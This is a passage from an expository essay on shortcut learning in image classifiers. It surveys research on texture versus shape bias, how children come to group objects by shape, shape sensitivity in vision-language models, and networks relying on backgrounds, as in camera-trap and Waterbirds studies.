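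| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages ignore every answer that matched neither cue, and there were many. Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. A later study, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), shows the scale more clearly. They trained their own ResNet-50 and tested it on the same images. It gave the shape category for 11.7 percent of them and the texture category for 48.4 percent. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5 percent, but about 40 percent of its answers matched neither category. It is more accurate to say that the network rarely chose the shape category than that it nearly always chose the texture category.

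Geirhos and colleagues ran several checks. They told ten new observers to ignore texture, and these observers answered almost exactly as the first ten had. Another ten, told to ignore shape, still showed a substantial shape bias, so people apparently find it difficult to switch to texture even when they try.

Style transfer defines texture by the responses of a convolutional network, which may have made the textures unusually easy for other convolutional networks to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also made images without a network, by cutting object silhouettes out of texture pictures and placing them on a white background. People again relied on shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. The researchers consider these images harder to interpret, because a patch of bottles inside the outline of a bear does not separate shape from texture cleanly. Later critics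 took the weaker effect more seriously.

### Retraining on repainted photographs

The other half of the study is more relevant to whether shortcuts come from the data. Geirhos and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 architecture but changed the training data. Their new training set, Stylized-ImageNet, contains every ImageNet photograph once, repainted in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline, but its fur becomes brushwork that could equally appear on a bus, so texture no longer predicts the label.

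The method of Gatys and colleagues would have taken far too long for more than a million pictures, so the researchers used a faster one. It rescales each filter's responses to the photograph until their average and spread match those for the painting, then turns the result back into a picture. Using different methods for training and for the cue-conflict test also meant that the network could not do well on the test just by getting used to one technique's quirks.

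To check that the repainting had really removed the local cues, they trained BagNets on it. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent:

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Repainting the images reduced accuracy more when the network used smaller patches, while the full ResNet-50 lost comparatively little. Some local information must have survived, because guessing would give only 0.5 percent. A patch of 33 pixels can contain shapes such as an eye or the curve of a beak, so a network that uses only small patches is not necessarily using only texture.

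Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22 to 81 percent, and in many categories the bias was nearly as high as people's. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, so the new training changed an existing preference. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

The experiment shows that the architecture does not prevent a network from classifying objects by shape, which is strong evidence against the idea that a network needs a brain's structure to group these objects roughly as we do. But because texture does not predict the label in Stylized-ImageNet, the experiment cannot show what the same architecture would do if texture and shape predicted it equally well. A similar network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, also preferred texture,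 so if the data caused this preference, the cause was something that ordinary photographs share.

Texture bias is also a strange kind of fault, because texture continues to predict the category in new photographs. In the tank story, the weather happened to differ between the two days of photography, whereas elephants have the same kind of skin wherever they are photographed. Networks that stop relying on texture lose accuracy. The network trained only on repainted pictures named the exact category of 60.2 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1 percent for the standard network.

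A rule based on texture is a shortcut because it fails in other conditions. The standard ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of only 16.4 percent on Stylized-ImageNet. The network retrained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 82.6 percent on ordinary photographs, though its earlier training on ImageNet may have helped. In one set of tests with distortions such as added noise and low contrast, it also did better than the standard network on all of them except blur, although it had never trained on any of them.

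Results were more mixed on a larger benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption. The standard network had an error score of 76.7, and the network trained only on repainted pictures did slightly worse, at 77.3. Training on both sets of pictures lowered the score to 69.3. A stronger preference for shape is therefore not enough to make a network robust, and some of the benefit probably came from the greater variety of pictures.

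### What else moves the preference

Hermann and colleagues asked whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with shape as the correct label in some runs and texture in others. The fairest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters made up of many copies of a small letter. An H built from small S's has the "shape" H and the "texture" S, and since both are letters, neither task is harder in principle. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet also learned it with fewer examples and less training.

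So the preference for texture does not come from an inability to learn shape. Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause in data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly altering training pictures to give the network more variety. Developers usually enlarge a random piece of each photograph, which may be as small as 8 percent of the picture. If the photograph shows an elephant, the piece may show only skin but still be labelled "elephant". When the researchers always cropped around the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent.

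They then kept the random crops and added other alterations one after another. All the figures are percentages, and the last column is accuracy for the single best guess:

| Training, each row adding to the one above | Shape bias | Images classified by shape | Images classified by texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| Distorted colours | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
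| Blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64 percent | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

The network could learn to favour shape without paintings. Blur, noise and odd colours, which resemble what people see in fog, at dusk or in peripheral vision, raised the shape bias only to 36.1 percent on their own. It passed 50 percent after the researchers also made each crop cover at least 64 percent of the picture and applied the alterations more often. As with Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell as shape bias rose.

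The training objective had a smaller effect. One hypothesis was that labels push networks towards texture, because ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog with similar shapes. Hermann and colleagues tested networks that first learned without labels and only then had a final stage trained with labels. Some had a higher shape bias than normal and some a lower one. A ResNet-50 that had learned to detect how far a picture was rotated had a shape bias of 32.3 percent, against 21.9 for its counterpart trained with labels. Its score was higher mainly because it classified far fewer images by texture, as it classified only slightly more by shape (14.2 percent against 13.5). The best ResNet-50 that first learned without labels scored 37.0 percent, while one trained in the ordinary way with labels and the same alterations to the pictures scored 40.4, so the alterations seem to have mattered more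 than the objective.

Architecture also mattered somewhat, but not in the way the Dreyfuses' argument would suggest. Hermann and colleagues tested three networks from the CORnet family, whose designers modelled them on the primate visual system. Their shape biases were 14.9, 20.3 and 36.7 percent, within the range of ordinary networks. The network with a shape bias of 20.3 percent best matched measurements from primate brains and behaviour. These results count against the claim that each step towards the brain's structure brings a network's groupings closer to ours. They do not refute the claim that a close copy of the brain would generalise as we do, because these networks copy only a few of its features, such as its recurrent connections.

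The texture-biased networks had not discarded shape. Hermann and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted a simple classifier to the activity of their inner layers. The classifier used AlexNet's convolutional layers to identify the shape of a cue-conflict image 77.9 percent of the time and the texture 65.6 percent of the time. Much of the information about shape disappeared only in the last layers, where the network assigns a category. AlexNet seems to detect the cat's outline but give it little weight, which is closer to a different measure of similarity than to a failure to detect shape.

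### Whether children learn to go by shape

The observers in Geirhos and colleagues' study were adults who had been looking at cats and elephants for two decades or more. Their preference for shape could come from the structure of the human brain or from what they had learned. Studies of children can help distinguish between these explanations.

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) adapted the cue-conflict test for schoolchildren in Switzerland by building a game around it and giving them unlimited time to answer. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, they report that children aged four to six already chose the shape in 88 percent of the answers that matched either cue, so the preference largely forms before school age.

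Psychologists had been studying a related preference since 1988, when Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published their work on how children extend new words. In such experiments, a child sees an unfamiliar object with a made-up name such as "dax", and then other objects that match it only in shape, only in texture or only in size. When asked which of them is also a dax, children from about the age of two tend to choose the one with the same shape. This task differs from naming a cat with the wrong skin because it uses new objects and asks for a comparison. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) argued that networks should be given the same test, and found that most of them tended to match objects by shape.

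Children can learn to prefer shape through training. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) worked with 17-month-olds, who are too young to extend names by shape consistently. In weekly play sessions over seven weeks, eight of them learned four made-up names, each for a pair of objects alike only in shape. The researchers then showed them new objects with new names. The trained children chose the object of the same shape 70 percent of the time, while eight untrained children did so 34 percent of the time, about chance. By their parents' count, the trained children learned about three times as many new object names at home during the study as the untrained children.

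In a second experiment, children who played with the same objects without hearing names did not go on to extend new names by shape. Neither did children who were taught four categories based on colour or texture. This second group extended each name they had been taught by the colour or texture it went with, much as a network trained on texture labels learns texture.

If the preference for shape comes from learning names, it should vary with the names and objects around a child. Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues tested this with the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon who have fewer manufactured goods around them than people in the United States. Artefacts such as cups come in many materials but few shapes, whereas the material or colour of a plant can matter as much as its shape. *The origins of the shape bias* reports that 60 percent of American children applied a new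 name to an object of the same shape, compared with 32 percent of Tsimane' children, who chose among objects matching in shape, material or colour. Among adults, the figures were 69 percent for Americans and 46 and 41 percent for two Tsimane' groups, neither of which showed a clear preference. Tsimane' participants mostly avoided objects that matched in no respect, so they understood the task.

Each person answered only one question, and the American adults saw photographs while the Tsimane' saw real objects. The languages also differ in how they mark whether a word refers to a thing or a material. The study therefore does not show whether the difference comes from objects, words or customs. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, reviewing this research in *Lessons from the Shape Bias*, regard children's preference for shape as robust but warn that seemingly minor changes to the task or the participants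 affect the results. The origin of the preference is still disputed, although *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes evidence that attention to shape grows with the number of nouns a child knows.

On this evidence, our sense that two things are of the same type depends partly on examples, as a network's does. That fits what the Dreyfuses called socialisation and Goodman called entrenchment. It also weakens the contrast between a human standard and a network's standard, because some people's choices were much less tied to shape than those of the observers in the laboratory. The networks' choices vary too. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report in *Would you still call this Dax?* that current vision-language models, like people, more readily keep a new name for an object when its texture changes than when its shape does.

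Learning may still need something to start from. The 17-month-olds learned four names over a few hours of play, and this changed how they treated objects they had never seen. ResNet-50 needed 60 passes through more than a million repainted photographs. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the children must have been able to notice that two objects made of different materials had the same shape. Smith and colleagues leave open whether children already have a representation of shape or build it while learning the names.

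## The texture finding measured again

In the original experiment, networks usually classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. This result doesn't establish that networks depend on texture when they classify ordinary photographs, although many readers concluded that it did. When shape and texture conflict, a network may follow texture just because it is conspicuous, even if the network would do nearly as well without it. Two later studies examined how much networks depend on texture, and both found that the original images exaggerated it.

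### Complaints about the original images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) contradict the original paper in their title, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They have three complaints about the cue-conflict test:

- Style transfer copies more than texture. It also brings over colour and small pieces of shape, so an image that combines a boat with the "texture" of a chair contains parts of a chair's outline.
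- The texture fills the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up evidence from all over the picture, so it receives more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

Good evidence supports the complaint about backgrounds. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from the background. Shape bias rose consistently, by about as much as training on Stylized-ImageNet raises it. So part of the networks' apparent preference for texture came from how much of the picture it covered.

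Another problem is that people often cannot tell what the textures are, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked 88 people to name shapes and textures, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if people agree no more than they would by chance. For the original images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture.

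Some people may therefore have chosen the shape because they could not recognise the texture. This might also explain why people who were trying to ignore shape still chose it about 70 percent of the time in the original study, a result that Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) recall in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*

### Taking away one cue at a time

Instead of setting two cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, in five conditions:

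- the original photograph;
- global shape disrupted, by cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces;
- local shape disrupted, by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide;
- texture reduced, with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges;
- colour removed.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, as briefly as in the original experiment, and then chose from 16 written names or clicked "not clear". The table shows what percentage of their accuracy on the original photographs people and networks kept:

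| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (transformer trained on captioned pictures) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

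The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, and nearly three quarters when the shuffling broke up local shape, meaning the form of small parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like this one depend mainly on local shape. Modern training, which runs longer and alters the pictures in more varied ways, more than doubled the accuracy that the same architecture kept without local shape. This suggests that training is the main cause, but better training does not always solve the problem, since EfficientNet kept only 24 percent of its accuracy.

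However, the comparison between 80 and 28 percent is not quite fair, because the two treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A filter that removed all the texture might have lowered the network's accuracy much more. The choice of categories matters too. When Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, it kept only 62 percent of its accuracy on average after the filter reduced texture, perhaps because the full list contains many breeds and species that differ mainly in their coats. Local shape was still the more important cue in 88 percent of categories.

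The comparison between people and networks is safer because both saw the same altered pictures, but the size of the gap depends on how one scores the networks. Burgert and colleagues counted a network as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. Counting its top answer instead raises the ResNet-50's figure from 28 to 36 percent, which is still less than half the figure for people.

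It is less clear why people did so well. Shuffling 36 pieces destroys an object's outline, so people must have recognised three quarters of these pictures from fragments. Yet the BagNet networks had also done well with fragments of about this size. The difference may be that a BagNet examines overlapping patches, so any small part appears whole in at least one of them. Shuffling, however, cuts through eyes and wheels and creates false edges where the pieces meet. People may be better than the networks at ignoring these edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts could affect the networks.

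They then applied the same method to ResNet-50s trained on other kinds of images. On five collections of everyday photographs, the networks again depended most on local shape. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended much more on texture than the others, and also on colour.

This is good evidence that the training data determine much of a network's preference, because the architecture was the same throughout. The preferences also make sense, since colour helps doctors read stained tissue and skin lesions, and a field seen from above has a characteristic texture but no characteristic outline. When the researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet, though, the aerial classifiers depended slightly more on shape, and some lost up to 20 percent less accuracy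 without texture or colour.

### What the shape-bias score hides

Kim and colleagues also object to the score itself, because a ratio hides how often a network recognises either cue. Suppose one network gives the shape category for 8 percent of the images and the texture category for 2 percent, while another gives them for 80 and 20 percent:

8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

Both have a shape bias of 80 percent, but the first recognises neither the shape nor the texture in nine out of ten images, while the second always recognises one of them.

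A network can therefore raise its shape bias score by getting worse at recognising texture, without getting any better at recognising shape. Kim and colleagues saw this when they stored the weights of trained ResNets at decreasing precision, from 32 bits per number down to 2. The networks became less accurate and less able to recognise either shape or texture, yet their shape bias on the original images went up.

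At least one reported increase in shape bias is real. Hermann and colleagues reported shape and texture answers separately, so readers can check that training on their altered pictures led the network to classify more images by shape.

Another objection is that the test cuts the list of possible answers from 1,000 categories to 16. If a network's first choice for a picture is "rabbit", which is not on the short list, and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that, with the short list, convolutional networks matched the shape in 20 percent of the original images and the texture in 30 percent. With the full list, they matched the shape in only 4 percent and the texture in 21 percent. Using the full list corrects the fault and makes the texture preference look stronger, because the shape's share of the matching answers falls from 40 percent to 16.

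To replace the old test, Kim and colleagues made 6,000 images, each showing either a shape or a texture. They used ten categories that people know by their shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people know by their surface, such as brain coral. Agreement between people was much better, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The new score depends on how high the network ranks the right category among all its categories. First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100, and the average over the images for each cue is the network's sensitivity to that cue. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. For a ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images.

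A value of 0.49 means that the network can use either cue about equally well when it gets a clean example. It does not measure which cue would determine the network's answer if both were in the same picture, which is what the original experiment tested. Burgert and colleagues' method does not measure that either, because it measures how much worse a network performs without a cue. So their title is too strong if "biased" means that networks classify by texture when the cues conflict. Older networks do classify the original images that way, but those images exaggerate the tendency, and it poorly predicts how the networks handle ordinary photographs.

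### Parts and their arrangement

People and older networks still differ after both critiques, but the difference now seems to have less to do with texture than with how they use local and overall shape. Older networks need the small parts of an object to be intact and take little account of how the parts fit together.

The best evidence about arrangement comes from Doshi and colleagues, who used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. In one arrangement the pieces might show a wolf, and in another an elephant. There were 72 such pairs and nine possible animals. A network passes a pair only if it names both animals correctly, which would happen about once in 81 pairs by guessing. A network that only noted which pieces were present would give the same answer to both pictures and never pass. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and the share of pairs passed,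 both in percent:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| Vision transformer trained on labelled pictures | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| SigLIP, a similar transformer trained on captioned pictures | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels | 84.1 | 61.1 |

A standard ResNet-50 passed 16.7 percent of the pairs. The best networks came close to people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. SigLIP is the same type and size of network as the ordinary vision transformer and has almost the same ImageNet accuracy, so neither architecture nor accuracy can explain why one passed three times as many pairs as the other. The cause must lie in their training, but SigLIP's training data differs in both amount and kind, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

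Training on Stylized-ImageNet, which greatly raises shape bias, made little or no difference to this score. Doshi and colleagues found that the parts of a picture that most affected such a network's answers were often small patches with a lot of texture. The network had apparently learned from the repainted photographs to disregard certain surfaces, but had learned much less about how whole objects are put together.

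People can also recognise an object from a broken outline by mentally joining the fragments. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on this task. The researchers replaced the outlines of everyday objects with dots or short line segments, and varied the number of fragments. With only 35 percent of the fragments left, people still chose the right category out of 12 half the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing. Without practice on such pictures, most networks barely did better than guessing. Even after the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the networks' internal activity, using 120 practice pictures for each condition, most networks still did much worse than people.

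People did better with line segments than with dots, because a segment shows which way the outline runs. Networks also did better with segments, though by a smaller margin on average, and networks with a larger margin did better overall. The number of training images mattered most, with a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on the fragments, and architecture mattered much less. Only networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy, and GPT-4o, a commercial model that handles both text and images, nearly matched it.

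Given enough pictures, networks can learn to join fragments without the particular connections in the visual cortex that neuroscientists have usually credited for this ability. This makes it harder to argue that a network needs the brain's wiring to see as we do. But no child sees five billion photographs, so people probably acquire the ability quite differently.

### Training with an infant's eyesight

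Networks are normally trained on sharp, colourful pictures from the start, while a newborn's eyesight is blurred, low in contrast and almost colourless. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from birth to age 25, and degraded the networks' training pictures to match. In one version, each pass through the pictures represented two months of life.

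To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, the program breaks each picture into wave patterns of different fineness and deletes those too weak for a child of that age to see. The remaining patterns carry most of an object's overall structure, while many of the deleted ones carry texture.

On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34 percent. The version of the method that most favoured shape reached 90 percent, about the same as four-year-olds. A more balanced version reached 83 percent but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, while a milder one reached 70 percent and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. Contrast was more important than blur, since poor contrast sensitivity alone gave a shape bias of 73 percent and blur alone gave 41 percent.

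The order of the pictures also mattered. The network's shape bias was lower when the researchers shuffled the simulated ages, so that it saw the same kinds of degraded pictures in random order. In the normal order, a strong preference for shape appeared by a simulated age of about 20 months and lasted as the pictures became sharper. By the end of training, texture was available again and predicted the label as well as ever, but the network still classified by shape. An early preference can therefore outlast the conditions that produced it. This is one way two learners with the same adult experience could come to group things differently.

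Lu and colleagues also tested their networks on scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape, which people easily notice. An ordinary ResNet-50 found the shape in 8.7 percent of these pictures, and the network with the strongest shape preference found it in 36.2 percent. The larger models did worse than that network, including GPT-4o at 15.2 percent, even though they were instructed to look for a shape.

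A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred photographs scored only 14.3 percent. Lu and colleagues warn that a high shape bias on cue-conflict images does not necessarily mean that a network recognizes objects by shape. Similarly, Lonnqvist and colleagues' network trained on Stylized-ImageNet gained barely half as much as people did when line segments replaced dots, whereas networks trained on fragmented pictures gained more and also had a higher shape bias. Even the best network in Lu and colleagues' study missed nearly two thirds of the hidden shapes, although it scored much closer to people on the cue-conflict test.

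### Models that learn from pictures and text

A vision-language model combines a network that processes pictures with a language model, so that people can ask it questions about a picture. Gavrikov and colleagues tested a wide range of these models on the original cue-conflict images. Most had a shape bias between 53 and 74 percent, compared with 22 percent for a standard ResNet-50 and 96 percent for people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape in image classifiers trained with help from language.

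Gavrikov and colleagues also moved one model's shape bias between 49 and 72 percent by asking it about texture or shape in different ways. This had little effect on how often the model recognised either cue. They did not retrain the model, so it must already have had access to both cues. In the models they could examine, the part that processes images passed information about both cues to the language model, which then gave one answer with almost complete confidence.

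This makes it harder to speak of a model's own standard of similarity, since the standard partly depends on the question asked. The same is true of people, as Goodman's example of the luggage shows. But neither the models nor the people in the original study could switch standards completely, and in both cases the images may be part of the reason.

The models' preference for shape also depends on whether they recognize the shape. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) tested whether models could pick which of three shapes matched a given one. With plain white shapes on black, all in the same orientation, the models were almost always right. When the shapes differed in texture and rotation, every model fell below 80 percent, while people remained at nearly 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, matched 79 percent of the outlines of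 familiar things such as cars, but only 63 percent of irregular shapes without a name. When asked to explain their answers, the models often compared a shape to a familiar object or called it "bulky" or "rough", and they sometimes described the same shape differently when it was rotated.

Small networks trained directly on the matching task made almost no errors, so the difficulty came from the larger models' training. *BareBones* (2026) examines the same weakness by removing all colour and texture from the pictures. The models Eppel and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

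Tests with invented names come closest to the Dreyfuses' question, because the examples leave the category open and the learner has to decide what counts as the same. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, told three models that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", then asked about a yellow cube. The models tended to go by shape, as people do. This tendency was weaker when the researchers described the objects in words, and the models gave colour more weight when the description mentioned it first.

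Tür and colleagues gave invented names to 90 objects and altered each object in up to 20 steps. They compared ratings from five models with 2,400 ratings from 30 people, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The two sets of ratings largely agreed on which kinds of change matter most, with added or missing parts at the top. They differed on how much an object can change and still keep its name. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's ratings had fallen below 3 on average, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

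Part of this may be a tendency to agree. When shown two entirely different objects and asked whether both could have the same name, one model, Qwen2-VL, gave a 6 in 30 percent of cases. But by the last step, people also rated unfamiliar objects about two points lower than familiar ones, as if a badly deformed chair were still a chair but a badly deformed dax were no longer a dax. The models rated both kinds of object much the same.

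## Backgrounds in place of objects

Texture and shape are properties of the object, but a network can also get the right answer from the background, such as the grass behind a cow.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) illustrated this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by giving photographs to a commercial labelling service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside picture, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". A handful of photographs cannot show how common such failures are, and the paper's experiment used wild animals rather than cows.

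### Cameras that never move

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. Every picture from a given camera has nearly the same background, and no photographer has chosen the view. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, showing 15 kinds of animal such as bobcats and coyotes. They trained a convolutional network on pictures taken at ten of the locations on even days of the month. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same ten locations on odd days, and on pictures from nine locations it had never seen. The table gives the percentage of errors:

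| Input | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |

The mix of species was similar in both tests, so the surroundings probably caused the difference. Cropping the images to a box around each animal halved the gap between familiar and new locations, from 22 percentage points to 11, but the network still made more than twice as many errors at new locations. The boxes still include some background, and lighting and camera angle also differ between locations. The figures therefore measure the whole effect of changing location, and the background accounts for only part of it.

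More pictures from the same cameras hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6 percent with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0 percent with half and 83.4 percent with all of them. The researchers estimated that the network needed about 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new locations as it did with 500 at familiar ones.

Models' ability to detect animals in pictures transferred to new places much better than their ability to identify them. Beery, Morris and Yang therefore proposed, in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019), using a general animal detector first, then a classifier trained on a small number of local pictures.

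### Taking photographs apart

To isolate the effect of the background, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated the objects in ImageNet photographs from their backgrounds and recombined them. They sorted the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, so a guess would be right 11 percent of the time. Their test pictures included:

- the background alone, with a strip of it repeated to cover the object;
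- the object on a background from another picture of the same class;
- the object on a background from a class picked at random;
- the object on a background that always came from one particular wrong class.

They repeated a strip of background instead of using a network to fill the gaps, because the network might have learned to associate flowers with insects and might add an insect.

Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40 to 50 percent of pictures correctly. Part of this accuracy came from the size of the covered area, which indicates how big the object was. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23 percent on the background-only pictures.

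Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges that could confuse a network, so the fairest comparison is between two sets of pictures that were both made this way. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 89.9 percent when the background came from the same class as the object and 75.6 percent when it came from a random class. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet lost 6.0 points, from 82.3 to 76.3 percent. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why it lost so much less. Training on more finely divided classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding pictures made almost no difference.

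For 87.5 percent of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network assign the image to the background's class instead of the object's. They searched for the worst case, so this figure does not measure the effect of a typical change of background. But some backgrounds caused this error for many objects. One from an insect photograph led the network to classify 52 percent of the non-insect objects as insects.

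Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but also coped better with misleading backgrounds. A small network with an ImageNet accuracy of 67.9 percent lost 13.6 points when backgrounds were random, while three with accuracies between 77.6 and 80.0 percent lost 6.0 to 8.7 points. If networks owed their progress on ImageNet to backgrounds, the more accurate ones should have been easier to mislead.

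Changing the training data had a larger effect. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored 17.3 points higher on such pictures than one trained on the original pictures, and it scored only 15 percent on backgrounds alone. Like networks trained on repainted pictures, it was somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs. The results support the flawed-data reading, because the network relied on the object once the background stopped predicting the label. The experiment does not show which properties of the object it used.

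### A few exceptions are not enough

Ordinary datasets fall between these extremes, since a few cows do stand on beaches. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds of either water (an ocean or lake) or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95 percent of each type have the matching background.

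There are 4,795 training pictures, and the smallest group has 56. The other group sizes below are approximate and follow from the 95 percent split. The last column shows the results of a rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it finds water:

| Group | Training pictures | Background rule |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,500 | always right |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,060 | always right |
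| Landbirds on water | 180 | always wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | always wrong |

The rule is right on about 4,560 of the 4,795 pictures, or 95 percent. Average accuracy alone on an in-distribution test would make the rule look like a good bird classifier. On a test with equal numbers from each group, it would score 50 percent, no better than guessing.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in several ways and recorded its average accuracy on new pictures, weighted to match the training mix, and its accuracy on whichever group did worst. All figures are percentages:

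| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Background rule, for comparison | 95 | 0 |
| One pass through the pictures | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| Long training with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Long training with the usual settings | 97.3 | 60.0 |

After one pass, the network scored almost the same as the background rule. This fits *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026), which found that the features a network learns fastest on Waterbirds lie in the background.

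After long training with the usual settings, the network classified every training picture correctly, including about 240 that contradicted the background rule, 56 of them waterbirds on land. Yet it still depended heavily on the background and got 40 percent of new pictures in its worst group wrong. It had apparently memorised many of the exceptions without learning what made them exceptions. This is a problem for the simplest form of the flawed-data reading, though its defenders could reply that 56 pictures are too few to teach a network what waterbirds look like.

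That reply is hard to maintain, because the same pictures were enough when Sagawa and colleagues changed what the network was trained to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures:

average loss = Σ (share of pictures in group *g*) × (average loss in group *g*)

Waterbirds on land make up about 1 percent of the pictures, so failing on them barely raises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the loss of the worst group. It works well only if the network is kept from memorising the training pictures, because a network that fits all of them has no group with high loss left to improve. With a strong penalty on large weights and an adjustment for small groups, accuracy rose to 90.5 percent on the worst group and was 93.7 percent on average.

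However, this method requires someone to decide beforehand that the background is incidental and to label it in each training picture, which is the kind of human help that Dreyfus complained about.

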